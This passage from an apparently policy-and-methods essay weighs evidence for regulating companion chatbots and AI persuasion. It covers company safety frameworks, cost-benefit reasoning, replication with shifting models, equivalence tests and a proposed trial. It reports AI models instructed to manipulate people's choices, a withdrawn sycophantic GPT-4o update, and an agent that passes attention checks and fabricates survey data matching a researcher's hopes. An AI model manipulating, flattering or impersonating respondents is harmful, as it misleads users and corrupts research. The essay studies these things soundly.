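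China's reminder rule changed between the draft and the final version. Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* reported that the draft would have had users told at login, and again every two hours, that they were talking to AI. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the final version requires providers to make this clear to everyone, but the pop-ups, including one after every two consecutive hours of use, are for people who show signs of excessive dependence.

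This is better targeted, but it requires the provider to recognise dependence, which is rare, so there will be false alarms. An unnecessary pop-up is only a nuisance. But the Measures also require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to life, and a false alarm there could expose a teenager's private conversations to a parent. A classifier that is accurate enough to trigger pop-ups may therefore not be accurate enough to decide when to contact a guardian.

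### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the tracked categories and required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

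In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that many persuasion risks need solutions at the level of society and that the category doesn't fit its criteria. He found this unconvincing. The passage he quotes doesn't identify which of the five criteria persuasion fails, and the evidence is mixed. Persuasion is easier to measure than most AI risks, since researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of people. AI has beaten elite human debaters, so at least some of the ability is new. Nobody knows how severe the harm could be. The best argument for excluding persuasion is the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because most of the change in opinion fades within months, though an election result would stand after the opinions behind it had faded.

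Manipulation returned to OpenAI's policies a year later in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The short section on manipulation cites no studies, so it seems more likely that OpenAI brought the category back because of the law than because of new evidence.

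Monitoring and experiments can't replace each other here. OpenAI can search its records for networks of fake accounts, which no laboratory study would find, but the records rarely show whether those accounts changed anyone's mind.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The same post estimated how many users showed heightened attachment. The evidence for the decision was observational, but that was sufficient. A company needs little proof of harm before it starts testing for something, because little is lost if the test finds nothing.

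Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, moving in the opposite direction to OpenAI's April decision. A model would reach this level if it could cause severe harm on a large scale by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the level but describes it as exploratory and the research behind it as "nascent".

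The company does have experimental evidence. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people's choices in simulated investments and their preferences for dietary supplements, and compared the results with a group that had no AI. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. King warns that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour outside it.

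That variation between topics is a problem for any single threshold. A model could be dangerous in conversations about money and harmless in those about vitamins, so an average score would describe neither. The framework also sets no number for a "substantial" change, and it's hard to see how to derive one from these experiments, because getting someone to move imaginary savings is far from causing severe harm on a large scale.

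Anthropic has been the most explicit about lacking evidence. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledges that highly persuasive models could be risky but says the company doesn't yet understand the capability well enough to include it. After more than a year of large experiments, the table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no entry for persuasion. That policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats, and the persuasion experiments haven't shown harm of that kind. But Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in a separate compliance framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements.

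The three companies had access to much the same research but adopted different policies. They disagree less about what the experiments found than about how much evidence they need before listing a risk.

### How much evidence a rule needs

The argument for acting early is that waiting also harms people. No feasible trial could detect a rare but terrible harm, so a legislator who demands one before acting will never act. When a measure imposes little burden and can be withdrawn, it seems reasonable to try it on weak evidence and observe the results.

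Critics can reply that rules based on effects that don't exist usually have downsides. They can deprive people of benefits, since some people do feel better after talking to a companion, at least for an evening. They also create legal risk. According to ZwillGen, Californians harmed by a violation of the state's companion chatbot law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) therefore suggests that companies may want to show the disclosure even where they think most users don't need it. Companies will then show more notices than the law requires, and people may learn to ignore them.

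The risk that legislators most easily overlook is false reassurance. Parents who hear that the state has regulated companion chatbots may watch their children's use less closely, and politicians may think they have dealt with the problem.

Google DeepMind applies a version of this reasoning to the security of its models. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. It argues that both points count against measures that would hinder innovation substantially. Others may disagree about how well society would cope, but the structure of the argument is sound, because the evidence needed to justify a rule should depend on how burdensome the rule is.

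### A reminder and a ban compared

Suppose a measure costs C and would produce a benefit worth B if the psychology behind it is right. It is worth adopting when the chance that the psychology is right exceeds C ÷ B.

Some invented numbers show how much the standard of proof can differ between two policies. Suppose a million children use companion chatbots and legislators value preventing one serious harm at $1 million. A three-hour reminder costs $100,000 a year in engineering and annoyance and might prevent 5 serious harms a year if reminders work, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they work is above 2%. A ban on companions for minors might prevent 60 serious harms a year if companions are the cause, but it takes away something each child values at $50 a year, or $50 million in total. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance that companions are the cause is above about 83%.

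| | Three-hour reminder | Ban for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the psychology is right | $5 million | $60 million |
| Cost | $0.1 million | $50 million |
| Chance of being right needed | 2% | 83% |

On these figures, legislators could adopt the reminder although nobody has shown that it works. Justifying the ban would require being 83% sure that companions cause the harm, and case reports and surveys can't provide that much certainty. The required certainty depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If preventing each case is worth $5 million, it falls to 17%. A government could also have reasons to ban romantic chatbots for children that don't depend on this calculation, just as it restricts what children can buy or watch without first proving that each item harms them.

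False reassurance can change the result for the reminder too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that passing the reminder rule leads legislators to delay by a year a better measure that would have prevented 20 cases. That means 2 additional cases in expectation, or $2 million, which raises the total cost to $2.1 million. The reminder now needs a 42% chance of working to justify its cost, and the existing evidence doesn't obviously support that. Legislators could reduce the risk of delay by making the rule expire after two years unless someone has shown that it works.

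## How to replicate findings about systems that keep changing

A chatbot may last less than two years, which is little time to show that a rule works. Researchers who repeated Bargh's walking study 16 years later could use much the same printed words. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment with the August or November 2024 version of GPT-4o has until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to switch them off.

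### Models that disappear or change

The Yale team's persuasion experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer available, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which will be shut down by mid-January. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A team that got 60 days' notice on the first day of an eight-week trial would have four days to spare, or none if it recruited people over several weeks. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave three for GPT-4o. It says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated access after a shutdown.

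Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying. It has committed to keeping the weights, the numbers that define a trained model. It also hopes to make old models available again at some point, but that doesn't help researchers who need to run a replication this year.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In a post about the overly flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since launching it the previous May. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls this problem "version-drift confounding". If a researcher tests one group in January and another in April, the groups may have used different chatbots. Randomly assigning people to groups and testing both over the same weeks keeps the comparison fair, but the result then describes a mixture of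 versions that nobody can recreate.

Researchers can avoid most of this by using a date-stamped version of a model through a company's developer service, but they can still lose control of the settings. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's replies are, from the newest version of its service. Researchers using that version can't exactly follow an old protocol that specifies a temperature.

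Missing materials are just as serious a problem. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues examined 85 software engineering papers that used language models. Only 18 both used OpenAI models and shared materials that looked complete. The team could run five of those and fully reproduced none. These studies tested models on programming tasks. A psychologist who repeats a chatbot experiment faces the same obstacles and also has to recruit new participants.

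Better reporting is an easy way to solve part of the problem. Under GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist published in 2026, researchers should give the exact model version and the date of access. According to the checklist's explanation, reproduced in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), they should avoid labels such as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4". Researchers should also publish their prompts and, where participants consent, the conversations. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, warns that companies may add hidden text to a user's prompt. A published prompt may therefore not be everything the model received, but the conversations still show what participants read.

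Users change too. Most people in the MIT and OpenAI trial were new to companion chatbots, and a team repeating it in 2028 may find far fewer newcomers. That difference could change the result even if the model were identical. Researchers can check this by recording each person's prior experience with companion chatbots, provided they recruit enough newcomers to compare with experienced users.

### Old materials or new ones?

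The team that retested whether lonely people anthropomorphize more kept the gadgets from 2008 and found little or no link. In a review published alongside Chambers's recommendation, John Protzko explains that a hostile critic could have dismissed a null result whichever gadgets the team used, by saying that times have changed if the gadgets were old, or that the study was no longer a replication if they were new. Protzko calls this the "updating materials trap" and urged the team to discuss it prominently.

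Researchers can replicate findings about changing systems if they first decide what the original claim covers. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, calling a study a replication is a "theoretical commitment" that both studies test the same claim. A claim that human-like chatbots increase attachment should hold for next year's chatbots. If it holds only for GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, it may be true, but it can't support a law that will apply to other models for years.

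When possible, researchers should run both versions in the same experiment, randomly assigning people to the old materials or the new ones.

| Old materials | New materials | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The claim holds for both |
| No effect | No effect | The original was wrong, or people have changed |
| Effect | No effect | The effect depends on something that newer chatbots lack |
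| No effect | Effect | Newer chatbots have an effect that the original study didn't establish |

The last two rows need a direct test of the difference between the old effect and the new one, which requires a large sample. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 780 people in each of four groups, four times the total needed to detect a single effect of that size.

If the old model is no longer available, researchers can't run the first column. They can plan for this by including a model whose weights anyone can download and store. They can also show people archived conversations, but those people can't interact with the model.

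Testing several models is even more important. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies to language models an error known in psychology as the "fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers make this error when they test a few examples of something and analyse the data as if those were the only examples that mattered. A study of one chatbot measures the effect of that chatbot, however many people take part. If true effects vary between models with a standard deviation of τ, and researchers test k models with n people per group in total, the standard error for chatbots in general is roughly:

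√(τ²/k + 2/n)

Suppose the standard deviation of the true effect across models, τ, is 0.15. With one model and 1,000 people per group, the standard error is about 0.16. Recruiting 10,000 people per group reduces it only to 0.15, whereas dividing the original 1,000 per group among eight models reduces it to 0.07.

The value of τ is invented, but models do differ. Even two versions of GPT-4o differed in the UK persuasion experiments. The formula also treats the models as a random sample of all chatbots, which is optimistic when a few companies train most of them in similar ways.

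### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A failed replication is much more useful if it can rule out an effect worth worrying about. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them had only a non-significant result to support the claim. As with the comparison between the chatbot Sam and a journal, such a result may just mean the study was too small.

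Before seeing the data for an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They use it to set an upper and a lower limit, then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the upper limit and one to reject effects below the lower limit. If they can reject both, the effect is too small to matter by that standard. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

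Suppose a company removes expressions of feeling from its chatbot, and researchers want to show that this changes dependence by less than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. If the true effect is zero, the number of people they need in each group for 80% power is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 429

The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold for each one-sided test. The 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% chance of failure between the two limits. A trial with 429 people per group could produce any of these results:

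| Observed d | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | −0.10 to 0.16 | Smaller than 0.2 |
| 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.38 | Real, but possibly smaller than 0.2 |

A larger trial can show that an effect is real but too small to matter. With 3,000 people per group, an observed d of 0.08 would be significantly above zero and significantly below 0.2.

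A trial with 429 people per group has 80% power only if the true effect is exactly zero. If the effect were 0.1, which is still within the equivalence limits, the trial would demonstrate equivalence only about 43% of the time.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That is sensible for a psychologist with a small budget, but a company could use it to set a large limit by running a small trial. With 100 people per group, the limit would be about 0.41 standard deviations.

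For safety, the limit should depend on how much harm an effect of that size would do. Suppose that dependence scores follow a bell curve and that the top 5% of users are in trouble. Raising everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations would put 7.4% of users above the same threshold, an increase of almost half, while raising it by 0.1 would put 6.1% above it. A regulator could reasonably decide that 0.2 is too lenient for a product with 100 million users. Halving the limit to 0.1 roughly quadruples the required sample, to 1,713 people per group.

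### Who is answering?

These calculations assume that people wrote the answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. In the ordinary five-minute version, the researchers suspected 8% of people recruited through Prolific of using AI, compared with more than 80% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks.

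These are estimates, because nobody knows which of those people used AI. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who either copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". The suspected AI users took longer than the others, so looking for fast responses would not have identified them. When the researchers asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. On MTurk, blocking copy and paste made the data worse.

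An AI agent can also complete a whole survey, which is different from a person getting help with an answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and produce data to match, which would be an automated form of demand characteristics. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity on a platform that tracks accounts over time. The distinction is fair, although one of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.

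Two studies in 2026 estimated how common AI agents are among online survey respondents, with different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents, flagged 11% to 16% of those on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than language models. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests designed to catch AI agents, depending on the platform. But not every failure was an agent, since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, and careless people working at home might fail more often.

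The lower estimate is also open to doubt because, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't examine. The detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But with 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, and someone trying to evade detection might do better than the agents tested.

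Careless and dishonest people are probably still the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk. Leib Litman, who co-founded a rival survey company, showed pictures of objects such as aubergines to problematic MTurk respondents who were supposedly American. 96% gave the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one ("eggplant").

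Bad answers can make an effect look smaller or larger than it is. If 10% of the answers in both groups are junk unrelated to the chatbot, a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations will look like roughly 0.18. With 40% junk, it will look like 0.12. Poor data can therefore make a harmful design look harmless, so data quality is especially important in an equivalence test. Agents that guess the hypothesis would instead inflate the effect. If they were 5% of each group, and those in one group reported dependence one standard deviation higher than those in the other, they would produce an apparent effect of about 0.05 even if the chatbot had none.

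Excluding suspicious answers is risky in research on attachment because people who use AI to fill in surveys may also be the heaviest chatbot users. Excluding them could remove the people who are becoming dependent. Researchers should screen people before random assignment and publish the results with and without anyone they exclude later.

A sample of real, attentive participants can still be too narrow. Most of the trials lasting weeks recruited adults in the United States or Britain, or students in Canada. Those trials didn't include the people China's rules apply to. Repeating a trial in a second country can test whether the finding applies there, but only if the sample from that country is large enough to be informative on its own.

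### A protocol for one claim

One claim worth testing this way is that, over eight weeks, people become more emotionally dependent on a chatbot that expresses feelings than on an equally warm one that doesn't. If that's true, a regulator could reduce dependence by banning such expressions without banning companion chatbots. The closest evidence is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which didn't separate the effect of expressing feelings from the effect of warmth.

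The researchers would recruit adults who were about to install a companion app, screen them for signs of crisis, and randomly assign each person to one of two versions. One might say "I missed you today", while the other would ask just as warmly how the job interview went. Before the trial, raters who didn't know which version they were reading would check that the two differed in expressed feeling but not in warmth. The expressions should be moderate, because Kirk's participants wanted future AI companionship most after using a moderately friendly model. Emotional conversations also increased that wish by 7.5 points, so people in both groups would choose their own topics. The analysts wouldn't adjust for those choices, because the version could influence which topics people chose.

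The version of the app without feelings is the main control. A smaller third group would wait eight weeks for access, which would show whether either version left people better or worse off than having no companion.

Each version would run on six models from different developers, at least two with downloadable weights, and each person would use the same model throughout. The developers would agree in writing not to change those models until the trial ended. The main test would use the average result across the six models, and the variation between them would give a rough idea of what to expect from another model. Equal numbers of participants would come from the United States, Brazil and Japan, partly because Brazilians and Japanese seemed to respond differently in the six-country experiment on human-like design.

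**Outcomes.** Participants would complete a dependence questionnaire in week eight. The app would then close for three days, with advance notice, and record how often each person tried to open it. A claim about dependence would need support from both measures, because people can guess what a questionnaire is for and can open an app out of habit. The app's records would also cover most people who stopped answering surveys.

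The sample size would be based on a smallest effect of interest of 0.1. Because both outcomes have to agree, each needs 90% power, which takes 2,165 people per group according to Lakens. Allowing for a quarter to drop out, the researchers would recruit about 2,890 people for each version, or nearly 5,800 in all, plus the waiting group. That is a large sample, but Velez and colleagues also recruited thousands for their eight-week experiment.

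**Stopping for harm.** An independent safety board would see the results by group during the trial. Anyone in crisis would get help from a person straight away and stop using the chatbot. The board would pause the trial if nine of the first ten serious events, such as suicide attempts, happened to people using the same version. If the two versions were equally safe, the chance of this would be about 2%. The board would also stop the trial halfway if dependence was clearly more than 0.2 standard deviations higher with one version, which at this sample size would take an observed difference of about 0.3 under a strict test. These rules couldn't protect against harms too rare to appear among a few thousand people.

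A team with no part in the earlier studies would run the trial as a Registered Report. The developers would supply the exact model versions, any hidden instructions and the usage records of everyone who consented, including people who dropped out. They could check the paper for private data but couldn't block publication. Before the trial began, supporters of the claim would review the plan and name any conditions they thought essential, so that they couldn't add new ones later to explain a null result.

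The result would count against the claim if the 90% intervals for both outcomes lay entirely between −0.1 and 0.1 and users had noticed that one chatbot expressed more feeling. Clearly lower dependence among users of the more expressive chatbot would also count against it. An interval from −0.02 to 0.14 would leave the question open, even though many papers would report it as "no effect".
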